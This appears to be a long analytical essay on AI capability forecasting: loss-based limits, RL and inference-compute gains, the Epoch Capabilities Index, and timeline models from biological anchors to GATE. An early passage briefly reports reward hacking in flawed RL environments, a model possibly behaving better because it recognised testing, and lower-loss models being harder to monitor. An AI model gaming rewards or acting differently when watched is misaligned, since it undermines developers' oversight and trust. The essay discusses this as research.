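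The first is that loss gives, in Kaplan's words, "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A company that reaches a certain loss can expect at least a certain level of ability, but RL may add an unknown amount. For example, a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have allowed a company to release o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. Even the lower bound isn't guaranteed, because a company that trained heavily on code resembling the test could lower its measured loss without making the model much better at anything else.

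Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards smaller base models with much more RL. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models. In Ivanov's data, the yearly gain at constant loss was about 52% (confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 ECI points by which the best models with downloadable weights improved each year. As a rough estimate, then, a limit on loss might at most halve the rate of progress. However, those models come from a period when companies could still improve their pretraining. Under a limit, companies would move researchers and compute into RL, which could speed up progress at constant loss.

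Kaplan thinks this route may also be more dangerous, because RL can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments. It found that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Anthropic also compared four models that went through the same round of later training. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Better base models seemed to learn more from alignment training.

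Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four models to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Better pretraining can also make models harder to monitor, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan responds that the models used for monitoring would improve as well.

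The third objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without making their products worse. A company might change how quickly it shrinks its parameter updates at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test on text formatted differently from its training data. It could also move some ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, after the official measurement. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, yet can be arbitrarily capable. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it. Lowering a model's benchmark scores, however, would mean either selling a worse product or lying about it.

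If a limit gave companies a reason to report higher losses, forecasters would have the same problem as regulators. OpenAI's losses up to 2026 are informative partly because the company was trying to minimize them. New figures would not be comparable with these, and a formula fitted to the old figures to predict capability from loss would underestimate new models.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have committed to letting outside evaluators work in-house with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could check the reported losses, test the strongest unreleased models, and measure how much the same base model gains from different amounts of RL.

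## What trends across many models show

OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses for a few models, but most developers publish none. Researchers studying the whole industry therefore compare capability with release dates or estimates of training compute. If RL and inference compute raise capability beyond what pretraining accounts for, scores should have started to rise faster when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. They did start to rise faster in 2024, but the cause is much harder to establish.

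### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses to join dozens of benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

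expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both sets. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method doesn't force the capability estimates to rise over time.

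The slope determines how much of the scale a benchmark can cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. One extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by e^α, which raises the odds by 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

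A single capability score can't describe every model well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their capability scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### Testing for a break

A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight line, because it has more adjustable parameters. A test for a break therefore has to measure whether the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters.

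Epoch AI ran such a test on the 17 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 that had the highest ECI when they came out. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared error, April 8, 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, almost twice as fast, though the 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The bent line scored better than a straight one on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, both in the original data and in 80% to 90% of randomly resampled datasets.

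Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% from October 2024. A speedup of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months, for example, to five.

Ho and colleagues found a similar break in the ECI data, with progress 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. They also tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A detected break is therefore a reason to look more closely, and the agreement between the two tests adds little evidence because they used nearly the same scores.

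Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test based on prediction. The team fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the shape of the speed-up remains uncertain.

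### A break that came too early

The 90% interval for the date of the ECI break ends on August 19, 2024, 24 days before OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12. Taken at face value, the interval implies that progress sped up before the first reasoning model was available.

Part of the answer may be that the first test required its two lines to meet, so it could fit a sudden jump only by changing slope before the jump happened. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the line for ordinary models is at 132.6 on the day of o1-preview's release, while the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3. Extended backwards, the lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024.

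But ordinary models also began improving faster. In the same update, the best ordinary model's score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year, ending with GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but the difference between the two periods is large. Something other than long chains of thought probably contributed, such as better training data or RL on checkable problems, which OpenAI may have started using as early as 2023.

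### The WeirdML exception

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's April 2026 report was an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve machine-learning problems. The index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

Epoch AI suggests that the reason is WeirdML's unusual setup. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and recent RL hasn't focused on working under such limits. Epoch AI also warns that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a break could have gone undetected.

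If the first explanation is right, RL would have mainly improved models on tasks that resemble what they practised, such as coding with tools and many chances to test the result. Automatic grading would not be enough for fast improvement, since a program can grade WeirdML answers just as it can grade the coding tasks where models improved quickly. A forecaster should then expect less from RL on work that companies haven't turned into training tasks, even when the work is easy to grade. One benchmark is limited evidence for this, but the controlled experiments on Qwen models also found narrow gains.

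### The trend in 2026

The September 2026 update estimates that reasoning models have improved by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for ordinary models up to February 2025. Progress showed no sign of slowing by June 2026. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. At the start of September, Fable 5's score of 162.5 was still the highest in the data. The trend line had reached about 165 by then, but 162.5 is still within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval.

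The catch-up argument predicts that progress will return to a slower pace, which *METR time horizons now 10x year* expected to happen in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The ECI's steady line does not support that prediction so far. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, and Anthropic's fell faster too, so better base models could have offset shrinking gains from RL and kept the line straight. The 2024 break is also ambiguous, because a one-time step that companies spread over a year or two of releases looks like a faster trend until it ends.

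### Several changes at once

Epoch AI says its division of models into reasoning and ordinary ones isn't clean, because companies expanded RL, inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens over the same few months. They were also improving their data. A trend line can show when progress sped up, but not how much each of these changes contributed.

Running one model with different amounts of thinking isolates part of the effect of inference compute. In an earlier fit of the index, published with Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 133.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without extended thinking and 139.2 with up to 64,000 thinking tokens, so about half of the 5.6-point gain appeared only with extended thinking. Extended thinking greatly improved results on practice AIME problems, as in Ord's comparison, but the score on FrontierMath, which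 is much harder, stayed at 3%.

The effect of thinking also differs by subject. *GIM* (2026) treated each model as a separate test-taker at each thinking level. Going from medium to high thinking multiplied the odds of success by about 1.3 on logical reasoning, but only by about 1.13 on world knowledge and spatial questions. A general index built mostly from mathematics and reasoning tests would therefore rise more with more thinking than one built mostly from knowledge tests.

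### A scale without a natural unit

The choice of tests could even have produced the acceleration. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that nobody has a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of extra capability. Temperature has such a scale, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than it was. The ECI's intervals depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the data show roughly which models are better but not by how much.

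Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The slopes in the fit are supposed to correct for this, but they can only do so if the curves have the same shape. The mix of skills tested also shifted towards those that reasoning models are best at.

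METR's time horizon might have the same problem. Its shortest tasks are single actions, while its longer ones need many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from about 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis notes that the bend in METR's data comes at about that point. If so, the ECI and the time horizon would share a distortion, and neither could be used to confirm the other. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, so it would not have this distortion, which gives a second explanation of the exception.

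Lewis calls the evidence for this account far from conclusive, and the account probably doesn't explain everything. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in November 2024 and the full o1 four weeks later. Epoch AI scores that version of GPT-4o at 129.4 and o1 at 142.7. A slow drift in benchmarks over several years can't create a gap between models released a month apart, although the choice of tests does affect the size of the gap.

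The objection is more serious for the exact rates. In the 14 months from o3 to Claude Fable 5, the public index rose by 15.4 points, while Anthropic's internal version rose by 20.9, over a third more. Both use the same formula, but Anthropic selects its own tests and runs Claude in its best settings.

### Translating the gain into pretraining compute

Forecasters who start from compute need to express the benefit of reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI originally compared training methods by the compute they needed to reach the same loss, as in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. That method misses gains from RL, so Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) used benchmark scores instead.

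For a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating training compute to accuracy on one benchmark. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide it by the compute used for the ordinary model. On GPQA Diamond, the test of advanced science questions, this ratio was about 9 for o1 relative to GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet relative to 3.5 Sonnet, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

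The range is wide partly because small differences in score turn into large differences in compute. Suppose ten times more compute triples the odds of a right answer, and the ordinary model scores 50%. A reasoning model would then have a gain of 6 if it scored 70%, 10 if it scored 75%, and 18 if it scored 80%. The range is also wide because the researchers had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and because the gain grows with the number of tokens the model may use.

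The gain from reasoning also varies by domain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on practice AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI could compare, but were hardly better on GeoBench or a creative writing test. The researchers suspect that the gain is larger in mathematics because answers are easy to check.

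The scale in Ho and colleagues' paper allows a rough check for capability in general. On that scale, a model's capability rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and k averages 0.168 across three families of Llama models. o1 scores 0.51 higher than GPT-4o, a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21. Using the steepest slope among the three families would give 13, and using the shallowest would give 70. All these values fall within Epoch AI's range, but a spread from 9 to 70 would still leave a forecaster very uncertain.

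Methods other than RL can also produce gains of this size. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models look up passages from their own training data and vote over several answers. On MMLU, a broad exam, this matched the effect of at least 11 times more pretraining compute, and the gain again varied by subject.

Forecasters can also easily count the gain from RL twice. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year, with estimates from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a different index and looks at the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute. It estimates a factor of about 60. Both datasets include reasoning models, so these rates already include some of the gain from RL. A forecaster who uses either rate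 for efficiency growth and then adds a tenfold bonus for reasoning will overestimate progress.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much the extra compute should help, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. So training compute still predicted capability in 2025 for a model trained without large-scale RL.

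Training compute then failed to predict GPT-5's capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the hundredfold growth of earlier generations. Epoch AI estimates that it used around 6 × 10^25, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. A prediction based on training compute would therefore have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 scored 12 ECI points higher.

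Epoch AI thinks OpenAI got more from each extra dollar of RL than from pretraining, and that OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for experiments to do the same amount of RL on a model as large as GPT-4.5. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind. This tenfold saving on pretraining comes from Epoch's own estimate of the gain from reasoning, so it doesn't independently support that estimate.

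These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. A forecast based on a company's total research compute could still have predicted an improvement.

### Whether stronger models gain more

GPT-5 is enough to rule out a bridge that uses training compute alone. To repair the bridge, a forecaster would need to know whether the bonus from RL and inference compute is the same for every base model. The public scores include several ordinary models with a likely reasoning counterpart from the same few months. The scores below are from Epoch AI's September 2026 update:

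| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | ECI before | ECI after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 129.4 | 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 134.3 | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |

The weakest starting model gained the most and the strongest gained the least, which is the opposite of what the chess experiments found in percentage points. But a high starting score doesn't necessarily mean a low pretraining loss. An ordinary model's score can come from earlier RL or from training on a reasoning model's answers, as DeepSeek-V3's partly did, which leaves less to gain. The companies also used different and mostly unpublished amounts of RL. Random error produces some of this pattern too, because a starting score that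 is too high by chance makes the gain look too small. More released models would reduce the random error, but the other problems would remain until companies published pretraining losses and how much RL they used along with the scores.

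## Timeline models built before reasoning models

Good data on what RL and inference compute add to a base model only became available after o1's release in September 2024. The main timeline models of 2020 to 2023 had to estimate capability from training compute without such data. The researchers who built them knew that other routes to capability might exist, and some explicitly allowed for them.

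### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how large such a model would have to be, so Cotra based its size on estimates of how much computation the human brain does. The main versions of the estimate multiply three numbers:

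training compute = operations per second of thinking × seconds of thinking per data point × number of data points

The middle number is the horizon length, the time a model has to think or act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. The number of data points grows with the size of the model. With round numbers of 10^16 operations per second and 10^14 data points, the formula gives:

| Horizon length | Training compute (operations) |
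|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10^31 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^33 |
| 1 month | 2.6 × 10^36 |

Cotra spread most of the probability over a range of horizons and other anchors, such as the computation done by all of evolution, and left 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low. Combining this distribution with projections of spending, chip prices and better algorithms gave a median date in the early 2050s.

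This formula doesn't treat inference compute as a separate variable. It takes the compute needed to run the model from the brain estimate, and that figure only raises the compute needed for training. The formula therefore leaves out the option of training a smaller model and using more compute to run it on each problem.

The formula could account for RL through the horizon length, but RL would then require a very large amount of training compute. A language model gets feedback on every token, while a pass-or-fail reward for a month-long project arrives once a month. Ord's later argument that models learn little from such rewards rests on the same concern.

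However, the formula applies one horizon to all of training, while reasoning models combine a lot of quick feedback with a little slow feedback. Suppose a developer trains the model in the table on 10^14 data points with a 10-second horizon, then adds 100 million month-long RL attempts. The RL adds 2.6 × 10^30 operations, or 26%, to the total. Using the one-month horizon throughout would have taken about 200,000 times as many operations as this combination. Whether 100 million attempts are enough depends on how often the base model succeeds, which we can't infer from the size of a brain. Training a reasoning model is therefore closest to the shortest-horizon case in the table, and any weight on longer horizons pushed the forecast later.

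Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. The formula leaves out routes to AI that need less compute, so it is a better guide to the late end of that range than to the early end. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the AI boom but concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

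### Telling a model's text from a person's

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, started from pretraining loss rather than from the brain. In their method, the Direct Approach, excess loss (the part of the loss above the floor E) measures how quickly a judge can tell a model's text from a person's.

Suppose an ideal judge knows the probability p that a person would write each token and the probability q that the model would. The judge starts with even odds. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by p/q, so the logarithm of the odds changes by ln(p/q). If a person did write the text, the average change is exactly the model's excess loss. (If the model wrote it, the judge learns at a slightly different rate, but the two rates are close when the model is good.) To reach odds of K to 1, the judge therefore needs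 about

n = ln K / (L − E)

tokens. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token and target odds of 100 to 1, that is 4.6/0.01 = 460 tokens, or about a page. If a model could write an entire report without giving itself away, its report should be about as useful as a person's.

Under the scaling law, excess loss is A·C^(−α), so the length a model can write undetected grows in proportion to C^α. The table uses α = 0.15, roughly what the Chinchilla experiments imply.

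| Tokens before odds reach 100 to 1 | Excess loss (nats per token) | Training compute relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4,600 | 0.001 | 4.6 million |
| 46,000 | 0.0001 | about 20 trillion |

A human expert would notice less than the ideal judge. If the expert gets only a tenth as much evidence from each token, the model in the first row can write 4,600 tokens undetected, and the compute required for a task of that length falls by a factor of 4.6 million. A modest change in how perceptive the judge is can therefore move the forecast by many years.

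Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound on the compute needed. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) illustrates the reasoning with the example of a code repository. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced it, the AI can program. But an AI can also program well while being easy to identify, perhaps because it writes odd comments or makes fewer mistakes than people do. Matching human text is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a training method that uses less compute might also work.

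RL is such a method, since it can make a model better at the work people do without making it better at imitating people. In the earlier example, where RL raised success from 5% to 89%, an ideal judge reading a typical answer from the trained model would give odds of only about 10 to 1 that it didn't come from the base model. Picking the best of many answers has a similar effect, since the chosen answer may be better than what a person would typically write.

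The "upper bound" wording therefore allowed for reasoning models, but the method could not estimate how far below the bound they would fall. Kaplan made the same point in terms of capability in 2026, when he called loss a lower bound on it.

Even the upper bound depends on the fitted loss floor, E. This is the loss that a particular kind of model approaches as it grows, and it may be higher than the true unpredictability of human text. Finished writing often leaves out the work behind it, so predicting the next line of a proof may take a long calculation. If it does, a transformer that has to answer immediately may never predict the line well, however large the training run. A judge who can do the calculation could then identify text written by the model even when the model's measured excess loss was close to zero.

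In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that the framework would most likely be useless for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* still used it to estimate dates, and its default settings in May 2023 gave a median of 2036. That was much earlier than the biological anchors forecast, though Epoch AI said the output illustrated what extrapolating trends implies and did not represent its authors' overall view.

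### A model of takeoff

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used the biological anchors to study how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, to 100%. His best guess was that 20% would take a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and 100% would take 10^36. The bridge starts from effective compute:

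effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

The software term can include RL, because Davidson treats every algorithmic improvement as making each operation more effective. If RL made a model as capable as one with ten times as much pretraining, the software term would rise tenfold. This is hypothesis 1, in which every base model gets the same boost from RL.

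In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objected to constant multipliers. Transformers' loss fell faster with compute than that of LSTMs, the older type of network they replaced, so their advantage increased with scale. By the reviewer's calculation, a multiplier measured at 10^24 operations would be about 150 times too small at 10^36. The same problem would arise with RL if better base models gain more from it, as in hypothesis 2.

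The reviewer also thought that chain of thought didn't fit the software term. Researchers measured algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed result, whereas a chain of thought makes the model produce a different kind of text. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if some new trick of this kind led to full automation within a few years. The reviewer guessed well about where the next large gain would come from, as o1 appeared 15 months after Davidson's report.

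The full version of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* compares GPT-1 with AlphaStar, an RL system that DeepMind trained to play the computer game StarCraft II. The two had about the same number of parameters, but AlphaStar took more than 10,000 times as much training compute. This suggested that the hardest tasks might need far larger training runs because of RL. But AlphaStar had no general language model to build on. For DeepSeek-R1, which did, Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage took only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

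Davidson acknowledged that his model counts compute and software but leaves out data and training environments, and he warned that takeoff could be slower or faster depending on how quickly developers could produce them. RL has made this omission more serious, because the supply of good practice tasks affects how much a developer can gain from extra compute.

### Less training and more thinking

In Davidson's model, developers could also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute at runtime. For example, a developer whose training run was ten times too small could compensate by giving the model 100 times as much thinking time. His evidence included an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. One answer from the larger model would take 30 times as much compute as one from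 the smaller model, so generating 100 solutions with the smaller model took only about 3.3 times as much compute per problem, not counting the compute needed to score them.

This trade matters in the model because the many chips needed to train such a large AI can also run many copies of it. Suppose a training run of 10^36 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about four months. The chips must then do 10^29 operations a second. If one AI needs 10^16 operations a second to work at human speed, the same chips can run 10^13 copies, which matches Davidson's figure of about 10 trillion. Only tens of thousands of people worked on AI software at the time, so developers would have far more runtime compute than they would need to replace those workers.

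The table extends this calculation to smaller training runs. Davidson's examples use exchange rates of r = 1 and r = 2. A run that is ten times too small needs ten times more runtime compute at r = 1 and 100 times more at r = 2.

| Training run (operations) | Copies the chips could run at the full model's cost | Equivalent full-strength workers, r = 1 | Equivalent full-strength workers, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
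| 10^36 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10^35 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 10^34 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10^33 | 10 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

At the less favourable rate, even a model from a training run 1,000 times too small could do the work of 10,000 people. Davidson estimated that the trade could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller, and possibly smaller still. Including it brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. The five-year shift is plausible because he estimated that effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years without help from AI. At that rate, a 300-fold smaller requirement saves five years.

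The bottom row makes the very strong assumption that the model can productively use a million times more runtime compute. The reviewer quotes Davidson as saying that the evidence supported the trade over at least a few orders of magnitude, "but no more without additional tricks". From their own analysis, the reviewer estimated the limit at about three orders of magnitude. The trade was off by default in the draft, and the reviewer urged Davidson to turn it on because it had such a large effect on the results. The published report lists the trade as one reason why its median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors forecast.

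This allowance came closer than any other in these models to anticipating o1's use of inference compute. Its exchange rates also cover most later measurements, which generally fell between about 1 and 1.5 when researchers counted tokens. But its large effect on the forecast depends on training needing so much compute that plenty is available to run the model. The chips used for a training run of 10^26 operations, more than most Claude models released in 2026 needed, could run only 1,000 copies at 10^16 operations a second.

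Real models need much less compute to run. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second uses about 10^13 operations a second, a thousandth of Davidson's figure, so the same chips could run a million copies. The brain-based estimates of training and runtime compute were therefore both too high, at least for the models companies sell now. These errors partly cancel when we calculate how much runtime compute is left over, but both made capable AI look further away.

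### What improvements after training were worth

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI studied these trades more closely. They examined five techniques, including searching through possible moves, sampling repeatedly, and training a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique could save around a factor of ten in compute. They also warned that a company could use a model with expensive inference internally, or sell it to a few customers, before the capability became cheap enough for everyone, a pattern that reasoning models later followed.

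Estimates of how far such trades could go were less reliable because they came from models not trained to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the trade usually works over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that. RL can extend this range by teaching a model to use longer chains of thought, so a limit measured on earlier models would have been too low.

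*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which measures an improvement made after pretraining by the increase in training compute that would raise benchmark scores as much. The paper surveyed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, programs that manage a model's work (scaffolding), ways of choosing among several solutions, and methods of generating training data. Most had gains of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold.

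These numbers held up well for the first reasoning models, whose gains Epoch AI later estimated at roughly tenfold. The survey also covered many of the techniques behind those models, including having a model write out its steps, which some prompting methods already encouraged, and training it on solutions it generated itself.

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a forecaster could add the gain to a compute trend with almost no adjustment for the extra cost. By 2025, however, RL took a large share of training compute for some models, so a forecast also needed to include how the gain changes as RL grows. A survey of existing techniques could give the size of each gain, but it could not show how the gain would change as developers scaled one technique up ten-thousandfold.

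### How fast algorithms would improve

The most important parameter may have been the rate of software progress. Davidson followed the biological anchors report in assuming that algorithms for training human-level AI were doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, since most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years, and estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. OpenAI released o1 in the same year as GPT-4o with a ninefold improvement, a gain that would take about eight years at Davidson's assumed rate.

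The later estimates were much higher, at about 6-fold a year from Ho and colleagues and about 60-fold a year from MIRI. The table applies each rate to a hypothetical run of 10^26 operations in 2026, six years after the reference year. The last column shows how much cognitive work AI could then do under Davidson's best-guess thresholds.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute (2020 algorithms) | Share of cognitive work |
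|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson's assumption) | 5 × 10^26 | 0% |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10^30 | about 5% |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10^36 | 100% |

The first row can't be right, because agents already complete software tasks for a few percent of what a person would charge. The other two rows are also doubtful, because their estimates didn't come from steady six-year trends and include some of the gain from RL.

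The same training run can therefore fall anywhere from below the start of Davidson's scale to beyond its end, depending on the efficiency estimate. The effective compute in the last row is ten billion times that in the first. The largest saving Davidson expected from extra thinking time, a factor of about 1,000, is far smaller.

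## Timeline models since reasoning models

Forecasters who have built timeline models since o1 have had to account for a large gain in capability that came mostly from RL and inference compute. The gain could be a one-time jump, a few years of faster progress, or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The forecaster's choice among these assumptions affects the predicted date, and it matters more for more distant targets.

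### A jump, a spurt or a new trend

The table shows how many years AI would take to reach a target that needs 10^4 or 10^8 times today's effective compute, under four assumptions about RL. Each calculation assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year without RL.

| Contribution of RL | Years to 10^4 | Years to 10^8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 |
| One-off tenfold gain | 3 | 7 |
| Growth of 10^1.5 a year for two years, then tenfold | 3 | 7 |
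| Growth of 10^1.5 a year from now on | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Two years of growth at 10^1.5 a year multiply effective compute by 1,000, compared with 100 at the ordinary rate. The spurt therefore adds a factor of ten, the same as the one-off gain, and both bring the target forward by one year, however far away it is. If the faster growth lasts, it shortens the whole wait by a third.

A forecaster who mistakes the spurt for a lasting change will predict the nearer target four months too early and the farther one 20 months too early. For a target of 10^12, the error would be three years. During the first two years, the forecaster can't tell from the growth rate alone which of the last two rows is right.

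### Counting RL as better software

The simplest way to account for RL in a timeline model is to treat it as an improvement in software. Effective compute is physical compute C multiplied by software efficiency S, so RL raises S and leaves C unchanged. Davidson's 2023 model already allowed this, so its inputs needed updating more than its equations did. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that both compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. With the newer data, his model gives a median date in the late 2020s or early 2030s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything.

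This repair works only if the forecaster separates the size of RL's gain from the rate at which S will grow afterwards. A forecaster who extrapolates the growth of S from the years when companies were rapidly expanding RL is assuming the last row of the table without arguing for it.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has become less comfortable with effective compute itself. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, calls the idea that training compute is a single number determining capability "increasingly fraught". The group's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, using this conversion:

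ECI = 161 + 15 × log(E/E₀)/log(G)

E₀ is effective compute at the time of the update, when the best score was 161, and G is the factor by which effective compute was growing each year at that time. If G is 10, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points to the index. If RL's contribution faded and growth fell to fivefold a year, the index would rise by 10.5 points a year instead of 15.

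The new display makes forecasts easier to compare with test scores, but the assumption is still that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points at every level, whether the increase comes from chips, pretraining methods or RL.

### Splitting compute between training and inference

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives inference its own term. GATE is a model of the whole economy, in which investment pays for chips and research, better AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Its measure of what AI can do is

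capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run. ι, the inference multiplier, is the runtime compute a model uses on a task divided by the minimum. m, the exchange rate between training and inference, is called r in the earlier discussion of inference compute.

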